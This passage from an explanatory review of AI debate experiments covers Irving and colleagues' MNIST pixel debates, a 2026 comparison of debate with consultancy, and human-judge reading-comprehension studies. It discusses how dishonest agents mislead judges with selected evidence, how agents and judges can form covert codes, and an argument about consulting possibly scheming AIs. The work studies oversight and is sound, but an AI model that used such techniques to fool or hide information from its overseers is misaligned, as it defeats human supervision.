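| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment adds 14.5 percentage points to the mean honest win rate with six pixels and 25.5 with four. It helps because different lies need different refutations. If Alice has said that the 5 is a 6, Bob can use all three of his pixels against 6, starting in the top right corner. If she has said 3, he can show the upright stroke on the upper left, which a 3 doesn't have. Without precommitment, he has to use the same three pixels to keep 5 ahead of all nine other digits. Alice can wait to see which digit he has neglected and use her remaining pixels to support it. With only two pixels, Bob can cover even fewer of the possible lies, which would explain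 why the lack of precommitment hurts him more in the four-pixel game.

With perfect play, precommitment can never hurt the honest side, because any pixels that put 5 above all nine rivals also put it above whichever one Alice names. Irving and colleagues connect this to their view that short debates can be powerful because stating an argument in advance reduces the number of arguments a reply has to address. The commitment is much weaker here than in the prime-counting debate, though, because no single pixel can disprove a 6.

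### The advantage of moving second

The honest player always does better when the liar moves first. The difference is about three points with precommitment, for both four and six pixels. Without precommitment, it is 14.1 points with six pixels and 17.4 with four.

Irving and colleagues give a short argument for why moving second helps. Suppose Bob knows how to force a win when he goes first. If he goes second, he ignores Alice's first pixel and reveals the one he would have opened with. On his next turn he treats her first pixel as her answer to his opening, and he stays one move behind until the end. The judge sees which pixels the players revealed but not their order, so Bob wins as he would have going first. If Alice has already revealed a pixel he needs, he can reveal any other and count that one as her move, since his strategy works against any move she makes.

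So a player who can win by going first can also win by going second. The argument applies equally to the liar, and it doesn't show how large the advantage of going second will be. Part of that advantage probably comes from having the last move, when the search is most thorough and the opponent can no longer respond. A liar who hasn't named a digit can benefit most from the last move, because she can use the last pixel to support whichever false digit is closest to overtaking the true one.

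Averaging over both orders is fine for a results table, but in a real debate nobody knows which side is honest, so the better position can't simply go to that side. Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The debaters could make their statements at the same time, although this might make the game noisier or harder to learn.
- They could debate twice, swapping places, and the judge could decide who did better overall. This doubles what the judge has to read.
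- The first player could get a head start, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 points to make up for moving later.

A head start would be easy to add to the digit game because the judge gives numerical scores. It is less clear how to get such scores from people who only say who won, though Irving and colleagues think that enough random variation between verdicts might serve the same purpose.

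### From 59.4% to 88.9%

According to the paper's abstract, debate boosts the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tests. In the first, the judge sees one random set of six pixels and has to rank the true digit above all nine others. In the second, the honest debater has to win nine separate games, one against each wrong digit, and each game has its own six pixels. The second figure is the honest debater's win rate, and it doesn't show that the judge would pick the right digit for 88.9% of images if it had to choose among all ten.

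Winning all nine games is a demanding standard. If the judge tossed a coin for each game, the honest player would win all nine on about one image in 512, while a random guess among ten digits would be right one time in ten. But the honest player also benefits from having the lie named in advance, even when nobody selects any evidence.

Some of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% could come from having the judge compare the true digit with one lie named in advance, instead of with all nine other digits, rather than from the choice of pixels. Suppose the judge sees random pixels from a certain 4. It ranks 4 first 60% of the time, ranks 9 above 4 25% of the time, and ranks some other digit, but not 9, above 4 the remaining 15%. Its accuracy on the ten-way test is therefore 60%. If a liar must name one false digit before anyone sees the pixels, and 9 is her best choice, the same judge with the same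 random pixels favours the true digit 75% of the time. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy with random pixels and one lie named in advance, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The results without precommitment give a cleaner comparison with the random-pixel baseline, because the judge faces the same ten-way question and only the source of the pixels changes. Pixels chosen by the two opponents raise accuracy by 15.0 points in the longer game and 11.5 in the shorter one, where each player reveals two pixels. If the honest player has to go first, the gains are only 8.0 and 2.8 points.

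The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so even a difference of 2.8 points is too large to be due to chance in which images were included. But the paper reports results for only one judge at each pixel count, and a second training run could have produced a judge with somewhat different weaknesses.

Irving and colleagues suggest that the overall gain arises because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. Some pixels of a 5, for example, distinguish it from a 6 far better than others, and the honest player can find them. The revealed set can therefore be more informative than a random one even when the dishonest player chooses half of it. The opposite happened in the majority question about eleven bits, where every bit counted equally and the honest debater had no especially strong evidence to choose.

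### Digits that pass for an 8 or a 9

The six-pixel judge's mistakes on random pixels are spread fairly widely over the ten digits, but the lies that fool it in debate are concentrated on 8 and 9. It is particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think this is likely an artefact of the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has white strokes on the upper right and lower left, where a 5 has gaps. The most direct way to show that a 5 isn't an 8 would be to reveal a black pixel in one of those gaps, but the rules forbid it. Many 4s are open at the top where a 9 is closed, and the honest player can't show that opening either. The reverse lie should be much harder, because if someone calls an 8 a 5, the honest player only has to reveal a white pixel on the lower left.

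All of the liar's pixels here are authentic. She wins by showing strokes that the two digits share. To expose her, the honest player would have to show that a stroke of her digit is missing, but he can reveal only white pixels. The limit on the number of pixels may have little to do with her win, because revealing more white pixels would still not let him show a black one.

The judge can still partly detect missing strokes, though. Suppose a third of an 8's white pixels lie on strokes that a 5 doesn't have. Six random pixels from a real 8 would all miss those strokes only about 9% of the time, so a judge trained on random pixels should treat six pixels that all fit a 5 as evidence against an 8. The liar presumably has to find pixels where this particular 5 is unusual, such as a stroke that curls further than most and enters an area where 8s often have white pixels. If so, a successful lie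 exploits both the missing black pixels and the judge's weaknesses with unusual handwriting.

The paper also shows 12 sample games that the liar won, and half of the lies in them are an 8 or a 9. The same explanation fits two more games, in which a 1 and a 7 each passed for a 2, because a 2 has a stroke along the bottom that a 1 or a 7 often lacks. A 9 and a 5 that each passed for a 3 are harder to explain this way, because both have a white stroke on the upper left that a 3 doesn't, and the honest player could have revealed it. Irving and colleagues report no games in which players could reveal black pixels, so their explanation remains a plausible guess about the most common lies. Allowing black pixels would test this guess, because the advantage of 8 and 9 should shrink or disappear if it is right.

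### What the opponent adds, and who could learn to play this way

Irving and colleagues compare debate with random pixels but not with consultancy, so it is hard to say what the opponent contributes. Suppose a lone player chooses all six pixels, can defend any digit and wants a high score from the judge. If the true digit almost always has the most convincing set of six pixels, that player would usually defend the truth, and an opponent would add little. If false digits often have a more convincing set, an opponent who can break up that set would matter a great deal. The results table fits either possibility. The 2026 LessWrong post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares debate with consultancy in a similar game.

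The experiment also assigns the true label to one of the players, so it can't measure selection accuracy. Still, if the honest player can win on 88.9% of images, an agent free to choose its label has a good reason to defend the true one on those images, provided it learns the winning moves in training.

The search leaves that last step untested. It comes close to the best possible play by running 10,000 rollouts for every move of every game, whereas a trained debater would have to learn from past debates what to reveal and apply it to new images. Irving and colleagues describe one way such training could go wrong. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out each other's flaws. Since neither lies, they gradually forget how to expose lies, and one of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Playing against a pool of earlier versions can prevent such cycles, but not always. This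 problem can't show up in the digit results because the program searches afresh for every move and has no learned skills to lose.

The judge also lacks information about the game that a person would have. It treats the six pixels as a random sample, and its input doesn't record which player revealed which pixel, so it can't discount the three that Alice chose to make the digit look like an 8. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well debate works with a judge that accounts for how the pixels were chosen. It could also overestimate how well debate works with human judges, because their mistakes could be easier to exploit than those of a network trained on millions of examples.

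## Later image experiments: is the opponent what helps?

The 2026 LessWrong post on image debates adds the lone consultant that the 2018 digit experiment lacked and tests judges that learn from the evidence agents select. The post has not been peer-reviewed, but its author has published the code, the trained judges and a script that recomputes every table.

### Perfect players and a judge with four cells

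The author shrinks each image, cuts it into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. The judge is again a small convolutional network, and it receives zeros in place of the other 32. There are only 58,905 sets of four cells, so a computer can work out a frozen judge's scores for all of them in advance. The agents can therefore play perfectly, whereas in 2018 they relied on a search that covered a small part of the game.

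Agents can reveal black cells, which the 2018 rules forbade. But if the judge's input marks hidden cells only with zeros, a revealed black cell looks the same as a hidden one. In that case, the honest agent still can't show that a stroke is missing, and the results don't test Irving and colleagues' explanation of why 8 and 9 were such successful lies.

The images come from three standard collections: MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The author also makes a "whitened" version of each, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values does no better than chance and the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns. Whitening doesn't always make the images harder to classify. A network that sees whole images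 gets 97.00% of the whitened clothing right but only 90.51% of the originals, perhaps because the whitening uses each image's true label and leaves traces of it.

In consultancy, the agent goes through every class and every set of four cells, and takes the combination that the judge scores highest. In debate, the first agent names a class a and the two agents share the four cells. In the two-turn version, the first agent reveals two cells and the opponent then adds two. Against a frozen judge, the opponent doesn't name a class and only tries to lower the judge's score for a. The first agent expects this, so it picks the class and cells that reach

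$$\max_{a}\;\max_{\text{first two cells}}\;\min_{\text{last two cells}}\; p(a \mid \text{four cells}),$$

where p is the judge's score. Nobody assigns the true class to either agent, so the experiment can measure selection accuracy.

### Nearly the same result without an opponent

The table gives the results for a frozen judge that learned from random cells. The last three columns show selection accuracy.

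| Images | Judge accuracy, one random set of cells | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Average over all sets, no opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 90.44% | 95.25% | 93.53% |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99% | 71.95% | 93.00% | 94.73% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66% | 72.59% | 79.50% | 79.41% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61% | 50.62% | 73.30% | 72.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30% | 40.86% | 47.84% | 49.09% |
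| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04% | 31.53% | 40.34% | 44.35% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six kinds of image, by 4.8 points on the original digits and by 22.7 on whitened clothing. On whitened clothing, the consultant's answers are less accurate than the judge's own guesses from four random cells.

*Open consultancy*, another forum post, argues that even an AI that may be scheming against its overseers can choose its own answer, as long as training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This should produce honest answers only if the most convincing case is usually for the true answer. With these frozen judges, the most convincing case is for a false answer on about 10% of the original digits and half of the whitened clothing images.

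The last column makes debate look less impressive. Suppose a program draws the four cells at random after the consultant names a class, and the consultant earns the judge's score for that class. The consultant can't influence the cells, so it does best to name the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 sets. On MNIST, that class is the true one 93.53% of the time, even though a single random set leads the judge to the right digit only 60.59% of the time. Averaging helps because the judge's mistakes vary with the cells. Some parts of a 5 could belong to a 6 and others to a 3, but they all fit a 5, so 5 has the highest average score.

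Two-turn debate beats this average by at most 1.7 points on three kinds of image and falls below it by up to 4.0 points on the other three. The random baseline in the 2018 paper also used a single draw for each image. An agent that had to name its answer before a random draw might have come much closer to the debate result, but Irving and colleagues didn't test one.

The author had posted a smaller version of the MNIST experiment in spring 2026, as part of a research agenda. In that version, two-turn debate reached 94.84% and four-turn debate 94.98%, against 89.80% for consultancy. The later figures are within a point of these, but they are not an independent replication, because the author is the same and the design is almost the same. The earlier post presented the gap of about five points between debate and consultancy as validating the basic set-up. It compared the protocols with a single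 random draw rather than with the average, so its results did not suggest that the opponent might be replaceable.

Kovařík and Carey mention a 2019 extension in which Kovařík and four colleagues used debate to train an image classifier. The team first rebuilt the digit game and got results close to the original ones. The honest player won less often on FashionMNIST, which the team attributed mostly to its larger number of non-black pixels. These give the search about ten times as many moves to consider at each step. The large advantage of moving second mostly disappeared as the players got more search time, which suggests that it came from searching the last moves more thoroughly. However, the team tested its strongest players on only 100 images, too few to detect a remaining difference of a few points.

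They then trained a network on whole images without giving it the true labels. The network guessed a label, two search programs debated it before a frozen six-pixel judge, and the network learned from the guess only if the guess won. The network's accuracy was higher than the honest player's win rate in those debates, probably because some of the wrong verdicts cancelled out over many images. The search was so short that the debaters did little better than players choosing pixels at random. Much of this success may therefore also come from averaging over noisy verdicts rather than from skilful opposition.

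### Why a stronger consultant gives worse answers

The author weakens the consultant in small steps to see how it goes wrong, by making it a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its top-ranked options instead of always taking the best one. For each class, the consultant ranks all 58,905 sets of cells and averages the judge's score over the top k. It names the class with the highest average and shows the judge one of that class's top k sets, drawn at random. With k = 1, it is the perfect consultant in the table. With k = 58,905, the cells are random and its answer is the one in the last column.

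Suppose the best set of cells in a picture of a 5 scores 0.98 for 5. Most sets score low for 8, but three happen to look very much like an 8 and score 0.99. The perfect consultant finds them and claims that the digit is an 8. If k is 1,000, those three sets hardly affect the average. The top thousand sets for 5 might average 0.95 and those for 8 only 0.70, so the consultant names 5. An agent that picks from the top 1% also can make any set at most 100 times as likely as a random draw would, so it would show one of the three misleading sets at most about 0.5% of the time.

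In the experiment, the consultant's selection accuracy falls almost steadily as the consultant gets stronger, on all six kinds of image. Between random and perfect play, accuracy drops by 3.1 points on original MNIST and 22.8 on whitened MNIST. It is never more than 0.17 points higher at an intermediate strength than at random play.

Debate results stay roughly flat because the first agent controls only half of the evidence. It would need all four of the right cells to use one of the three sets that look like an 8, but it reveals only two, and the opponent can then choose any of 561 pairs to complete the set. A false claim succeeds only if it scores well with every one of those pairs. At full strength, results for the two-turn and four-turn debates are between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above those at the random end.

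The author also compares the protocols at their best strengths, with both debaters equally strong. Debate then leads consultancy in selection accuracy on all six kinds of image, by 2.87 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one point on the other four. These figures probably overstate debate's lead slightly, because its accuracy varies with strength and the author took its highest point after seeing the test results. The same choice raises consultancy's accuracy by at most 0.17 points over its result at the random end of the strength range.

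Judge accuracy, by contrast, rises at first on five of the six kinds of image as the consultant gets stronger, because a moderately strong consultant shows the judge more useful cells than a random draw would. It falls only when the consultant is strong enough to find the misleading sets. On original MNIST, it keeps rising. With each protocol at its best strength, judge accuracy is higher under consultancy on four of the six. But finding that strength requires knowing the right answers, whereas a supervisor who only wants honest answers from the consultant can draw the cells at random.

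Strengthening only the opponent makes the first agent's answers slightly more honest, because a false claim is harder to defend. But the judge does worse, because two of its four cells come from an agent trying to mislead it about the claim. This could be a good tradeoff if people will use only the first agent's answers after training, but it is a bad one if they will rely on the judge's verdicts.

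### Three ways to reward the opponent

A frozen judge treats every set of cells as a random draw. The author also trains judges on the cells that agents select, and uses these judges to compare three rules for the opponent. Under each rule, the first agent tries to raise the payoff and the opponent tries to lower it. The first agent's class is a, and the opponent's, if it has one, is b.

- Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent only attacks, and the payoff is p(a). Criticism costs it nothing, so the judge may become too doubtful of good answers.
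- Under the symmetric rule, the opponent names b straight after hearing a, before either agent reveals a cell. The payoff is p(a) − p(b), so it has to offer an answer of its own.
- Under the late-answer rule, the opponent names b only after all four cells are visible. The payoff is again p(a) − p(b).

A flaw in the symmetric rule brought judge accuracy down to 58.41%. If the first agent correctly says 5, the opponent's best choice is to say 5 too, and the payoff is then zero whatever the cells show. The threat of a better rival answer keeps the first agent honest, but the judge sees no evidence of this.

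The late-answer rule removes the flaw. If the first agent claims 5 and the judge ends up giving 0.5 to 5 and 0.3 to 6, the opponent names 5 and the payoff is zero. If the opponent's cells instead lead the judge to give 0.6 to 6 and 0.3 to 5, the opponent names 6 and the payoff is −0.3. Both agents therefore have a reason to choose their cells carefully until the end.

Forbidding the opponent from copying the first agent would also work with ten possible labels. The author advises against this for realistic tasks, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two answers to an open question really differ.

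### Judges that learn from selected evidence

In each training step, the agents look for their best play against the current judge, the judge guesses the label, and the program adjusts the judge slightly towards the right answer. This requires true labels, which Irving and colleagues had avoided using for debates. The author uses this training to find out whether debate helps for the reason the theory gives, and doesn't propose it as a realistic method. The theory assumes a judge limited only by how much it can compute, whereas a judge that mistakes selected cells for random ones has an additional weakness.

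Examining every possible play would be too slow because the judge changes, so each protocol tries 1,296 plays per image. The consultant draws 1,296 random sets of cells. In the two-turn debate, the first agent considers 36 pairs, and the opponent considers 36 replies to each.

Each debate also has a shuffled control, a separately trained judge that sees the selected cells but can't tell which agent revealed each one. A judge that gains from understanding the contest should beat its control. The table gives judge accuracy on MNIST for consultancy and the two-turn debates.

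| Protocol | Claims hidden | Claims hidden, shuffled | Claims shown | Claims shown, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79% | – | 94.42% | – |
| Asymmetric debate | 92.30% | 86.98% | 93.34% | 94.07% |
| Symmetric debate | 58.41% | 57.85% | 94.02% | 93.32% |
| Late-answer debate | 87.83% | 86.80% | 94.07% | 93.81% |

None of the debates beats consultancy. The consultant leads by at least 3.5 points when the judge can't see the claims, but the best debates come within half a point when it can. On whitened clothing with the claims shown, however, symmetric debate scores slightly higher than consultancy, at 76.10% against 75.46%. Each figure comes from a single trained judge, so a difference this small could easily be luck.

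When the claims are hidden, the judge in the asymmetric debate beats its shuffled control by 5.3 points. This could be because judges benefit from knowing which evidence comes from a hostile agent, or because the judge can use the first agent's cells to guess which digit that agent was claiming. The author points out this ambiguity. The other half of the table makes the second, simpler explanation more likely, because the advantage over the control disappears or even reverses when the judge can see the claim and doesn't have to guess it.

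A judge that sees the claim mostly learns to accept it, and its accuracy becomes nearly equal to the first agent's selection accuracy. This works because the judge's score still depends on how well the cells fit the claim. For example, it might give a claim of 5 a score of 0.97 when the cells fit a 5, and 0.90 when they fit less well. It accepts the claim in both cases, but an agent that maximises its score will still choose the claim that fits. This small penalty for lying can keep the agent mostly honest, as long as the judge can recognise a poor fit from four cells.

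The results depend heavily on the judge's task. The author also trained 13 judges to say only whether the first agent's claim was correct. Ten ended with selection accuracy between 9.8% and 10.3%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, and the best reached 20.4%, yet their training errors kept falling. The judges probably learned to reject every claim. If most claims are false, a judge that always answers "wrong" is usually right, but the agent then gains nothing by naming the true class.

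Four-turn debates on MNIST did worse than shorter ones, reaching only 88% to 89% with the claims shown, and the author found no clear explanation. The cause may be the narrower search at each turn, since a four-turn debater considers only six cells at a time to stay within 1,296 plays. When the agents could search every play against the frozen judge, two-turn and four-turn debates had almost the same selection accuracy.

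### Cells as a code

The consultant's 95.79% with hidden claims is surprisingly high, and it may not come entirely from what the cells show. An agent and a judge that adapt to each other can develop a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes this problem for a "prover" that selects parts of an input for a classifier. If pictures of both classes contain a fish and a fruit, the presence of either object doesn't indicate the class. But the prover can show the fish for one class and the fruit for the other, and the classifier can learn to infer the class from which object it is shown.

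The image game leaves plenty of room for such a code. Identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits, while a choice among 58,905 sets of cells could carry almost 16. A code would help the consultant get the judge to recognise the class it has picked, even though the consultant isn't trying to help the judge. The post doesn't test whether any of the trained judges relied on one. A simple check would be to keep the chosen locations but fill them with the contents of another image, and see how often the judge still gives the original answer.

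A separate experiment in the post shows that the agents will use a code if they get one. The author let them attach a one-bit message to each revealed cell, four bits in all. The symbols had no meaning at the start, so the agents and the judge had to develop their meaning during training. If messages could help a limited judge reason about the cells, accuracy should have risen. The author tried this on whitened clothing and original CIFAR-10, with the claims shown and the late-answer rule for the debates. For each case, the author also trained a matching judge without messages.

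The messages didn't help the judges, whose accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.3 points across consultancy and both lengths of debate. The judges did respond to the messages, but in the debates, between 70% and 87% of the information in the first agent's bits repeated its claim, which the judge could already see. Together, the bits gave almost no further information about the true class. Since a judge could always ignore the messages, the one-point drop is probably noise from training, and other differences of that size may be noise too.

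The result is not very surprising, because an agent can attach any bit to any cell, so the bit is easy to fake, unlike the cell itself. Four bits are also too few to make much of an argument, so the result is only weak evidence about debates in which agents can explain the evidence in words.

Letting a hostile agent use the same code can make it unreliable. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), an agent called Merlin selects a few features that should help a classifier called Arthur, while another called Morgana selects features that should mislead it. These features are higher-level concepts extracted from the image, not pixels. Arthur isn't told which agent made a selection. Training rewards it for naming the right class from Merlin's selection and for not naming a wrong one from Morgana's, and it may abstain. If Merlin and Arthur had come to use a fish as a signal for the first class, Morgana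 could select a fish from a picture of the second class, and Arthur would learn not to rely on that signal. Merlin and Morgana don't answer each other or share one set of evidence, so this is not a debate, but here too an adversary keeps the evidence connected to the correct answer.

*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) uses debate to explain how an image classifier reaches its decisions. Success at that task would not show that debate leads a poorly informed judge to the right label.

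### When random evidence is no help

The author concludes that the opponent mainly keeps the first agent away from rare sets of cells that fool the judge. The results with frozen judges fit this well, since weakening the consultant gives nearly the same selection accuracy as adding an opponent. The results with trained judges also seem to fit, since the opponent has no measurable effect once a judge has learned not to fall for misleading cells.

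The second comparison has a weakness, because the switch to trained judges also came with a much smaller search. The consultant examined only 2.2% of the possible sets for each image. If three sets out of 58,905 are badly misleading, it has only about a 6% chance of finding any of them. The smaller search therefore removed some of the danger that an opponent guards against, regardless of what the judge learned. Still, trained judges did better when the consultant searched more. On whitened clothing, their accuracy rose from 73.54% with 324 sets to 76.58% with 1,296, whereas more search had the opposite effect with the frozen judge. Nobody has checked whether the trained judges' improvement would continue up to a full search.

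The equal budget also puts debate at a disadvantage. An honest consultant gets four cells to support the truth, while an honest first agent gets two, and its opponent then gets two to use against it. The author thinks equal budgets are fair because a good protocol should get more out of the same amount of evidence, and suggests trying three cells for the first agent and one for the opponent. The judges may also matter, because they are very small networks and a more capable judge might learn to use the contest in ways they can't.

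Human judges are somewhere between the frozen and the trained networks. Unlike a frozen judge, they know that both sides choose evidence to win, but they can't learn from the right answers to questions that nobody can answer. If cleverly selected evidence still fools them, an opponent could be very valuable even if it only prevents the worst deceptions. Debate did much better than a perfect consultant on several kinds of image.

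Random evidence could replace the opponent in these experiments, but it would be a poor substitute if the source were a book. If one 100-character sentence settles the question in a story of 27,700 characters, there is only about a 1% chance that either of two random 250-character passages contains it. Averaging a reader's verdicts over many such draws could still work if irrelevant passages left her exactly undecided. But if the story's general tone makes the wrong answer seem just one percentage point more likely, that error affects 99% of the draws, and the decisive sentence would have to shift her by about 99 points in the other 1% to make up for it. So someone who knows the story has to find the sentence for her, and she then depends on that person's choice of evidence.

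## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

In 2018, computers could pick pixels but couldn't argue about a photograph in words, so Irving and colleagues built a website where people play the cat-or-dog game as both debaters and judge. The judge sees a blank canvas, and the debaters can draw rectangles on it while they talk. They may lie in anything they say or draw, so the judge can be certain only of the one pixel that each debater may reveal. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, because two people who could choose might both prefer to tell the truth. They also suggest a version with a hidden Wikipedia page and a one-word limit on what can be revealed.

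### What an unspent pixel concedes

A debater who doesn't challenge a claim about a pixel in effect concedes it. If Alice describes fifty pixels along the edge of an ear and Bob reveals none of them, the judge can treat all fifty colours as known. Irving and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel limit isn't serious, and that the only real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

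The inference holds only if the judge rules against anyone caught lying even once. If she forgave Alice for one false pixel, Alice could lie about the others without risk, because Bob would have already used his only reveal.

Irving and colleagues give an example of how the dispute narrows. Alice, who is honest, says that the picture shows a cat. She draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the picture shows a dog, can't admit that the eye is there. Alice could reveal the spot if he denied that it was green, so he accepts the colour but says that it is a blade of the grass the dog is playing in. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of her thin rectangle. Bob must now either claim that there is green there, which she can disprove, or explain why the blade stops. They continue until they disagree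 about one pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice then reveals that pixel.

All of these games were informal. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew the game, but they reported no counts and left formal tests for later.

Other people who tried the website found that most of the information came from the rectangles and the conversation. A judge could ask both debaters to draw boxes around the eyes and nose. Cats and dogs have differently shaped faces, so the dishonest debater usually struggled once the honest one had marked these features. Single pixels were less useful than the players expected. Whiskers are strong evidence of a cat, but one white pixel can't prove that a whisker is there, because light reflecting off dark fur looks the same. In one game, a debater revealed a dark grey pixel and said it was part of the pupil. The opponent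 then revealed an almost black pixel right beside it, which was the real pupil. The first debater had told the truth about the pixel's colour but lied about what it showed, and the judge needed the second pixel for comparison.

Some arguments also depended on facts outside the photograph. One honest debater argued that the animal's tortoiseshell coat proved it was a cat, because dogs can't have that coloration. A judge who didn't know this had to take it on trust. A liar could have invented a similar rule with equal confidence, and no pixel would have shown that it was false.

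Players also thought that fast conversation favoured the honest side, because an honest debater could answer at once while a liar had to check each new claim against the previous ones. Some of the honest side's success may therefore have come from the liars' hesitation, a sign that a judge wouldn't have against an AI system that lies as fluently as it tells the truth.

### Excerpts helped in 2022, but arguments didn't

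Four years later, a team at New York University and Stony Brook University ran a much larger test with text. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the team kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

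Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for the answers they were assigned. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story, each up to 250 characters. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if the answer was right and $0.50 if it was wrong.

The judges were 194 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They could look at the whole story, unlike the judges in a hidden-text debate, but only for 90 seconds. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both sides' excerpts, or with both sides' excerpts and arguments. They could click on an excerpt to go to its place in the story and check the sentences around it.

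Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three kinds of wrong answer. Some had fooled people who read in a hurry, some were ones that careful readers had judged the best of the wrong options, and about half fit both descriptions.

| What judges could use | Fooled hurried readers | Best wrong option for careful readers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story for 90 seconds | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
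| Story and excerpts | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Excerpts raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points, but Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. The released dataset covers about 1,470 questions, and three people judged each one in every condition, so a five-point benefit would probably have been detectable.

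Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result. With the arguments on screen, the median judge answered after 57 seconds, and giving people 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference in pilot tests. But 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Judges who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, whereas reading the arguments made no significant difference.

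The amount of material also influenced the judges. When arguments were available, each extra excerpt made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. Neither is a good reason to believe an answer, since a writer defending a wrong answer can also add excerpts and words.

The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in anyone else's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was the problem by paying professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, with further excerpts if they wanted them. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who did better. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and judged every question twice, before and after the rebuttals became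 available. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and excerpts without any arguments.

The judges could also abstain. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining was their best choice unless they were at least 60% sure. With arguments, their second judgments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. A later scheme raised the threshold to 75%, and the judges abstained more often. They were then right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without, and wrong about 13% of the time either way. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either scheme.

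Under the stricter scheme, the share of right answers rose by 4.1 points between the two judgments when judges saw the rebuttals, and by 3.4 points when they saw no arguments. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from a second look at the evidence rather than from the debate.

The rebuttals were reasonably well written and relevant. Team members rated a sample of them on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.9 for rebuttals defending right answers and 7.1 for those defending wrong ones. About nine in ten clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer. But with only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the rebuttals.

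One question in the study asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. In the right answer, the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and in the wrong answer, to bounty hunters who are after them. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that. The other writer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The line fits both answers, so the judge has to decide which writer interprets it better.

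### A judge who asks questions and decides when to stop

In 2023, Michael and colleagues, from the same group at New York University, let debaters keep arguing until the judge had heard enough, and hid the story from the judge completely. They started with the QuALITY-HARD questions, which at least three of five readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. They dropped any question that readers thought they could answer from one or two sentences of context, since a single quote might have settled it.

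Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal argument.

The judge first reads the question and states how likely each answer seems. The debaters then write their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's, so neither can frame the question first. The judge and the two debaters then take turns, and the debaters are limited to 750 characters a speech and 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge sees a round's speeches only once both are finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away.

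The judge can also write up to 750 characters a turn to ask a question, demand evidence or explain what is still unclear. In pilot debates where judges couldn't speak, honest debaters tended to stop too early, because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story. After each round, the judge updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either continues or ends the debate.

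The judge's score at the end is

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where p is the probability the judge gives to the true answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and then says 90%. If that answer is right, the score is −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. If it is wrong, the true answer has only 10% and the score is −3.32 − 0.10 = −3.42. A judge who never continues and leaves both answers at 50% scores −1 for certain.

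This rule discourages judges from exaggerating their confidence. Before the penalty for length, a judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 by saying so, but −1.35 by claiming to be 95% sure. The penalty for another round is only 0.05, so even a modest gain in certainty can make one worthwhile. Going from 90% to 92%, for example, improves the expected score by 0.07. Debaters score log₂ of the final probability the judge assigns to their answer, with no penalty for length, so a debater who expects to lose has no reason to end the debate sooner. Pay didn't depend on any of these scores, but everyone could see how they ranked.

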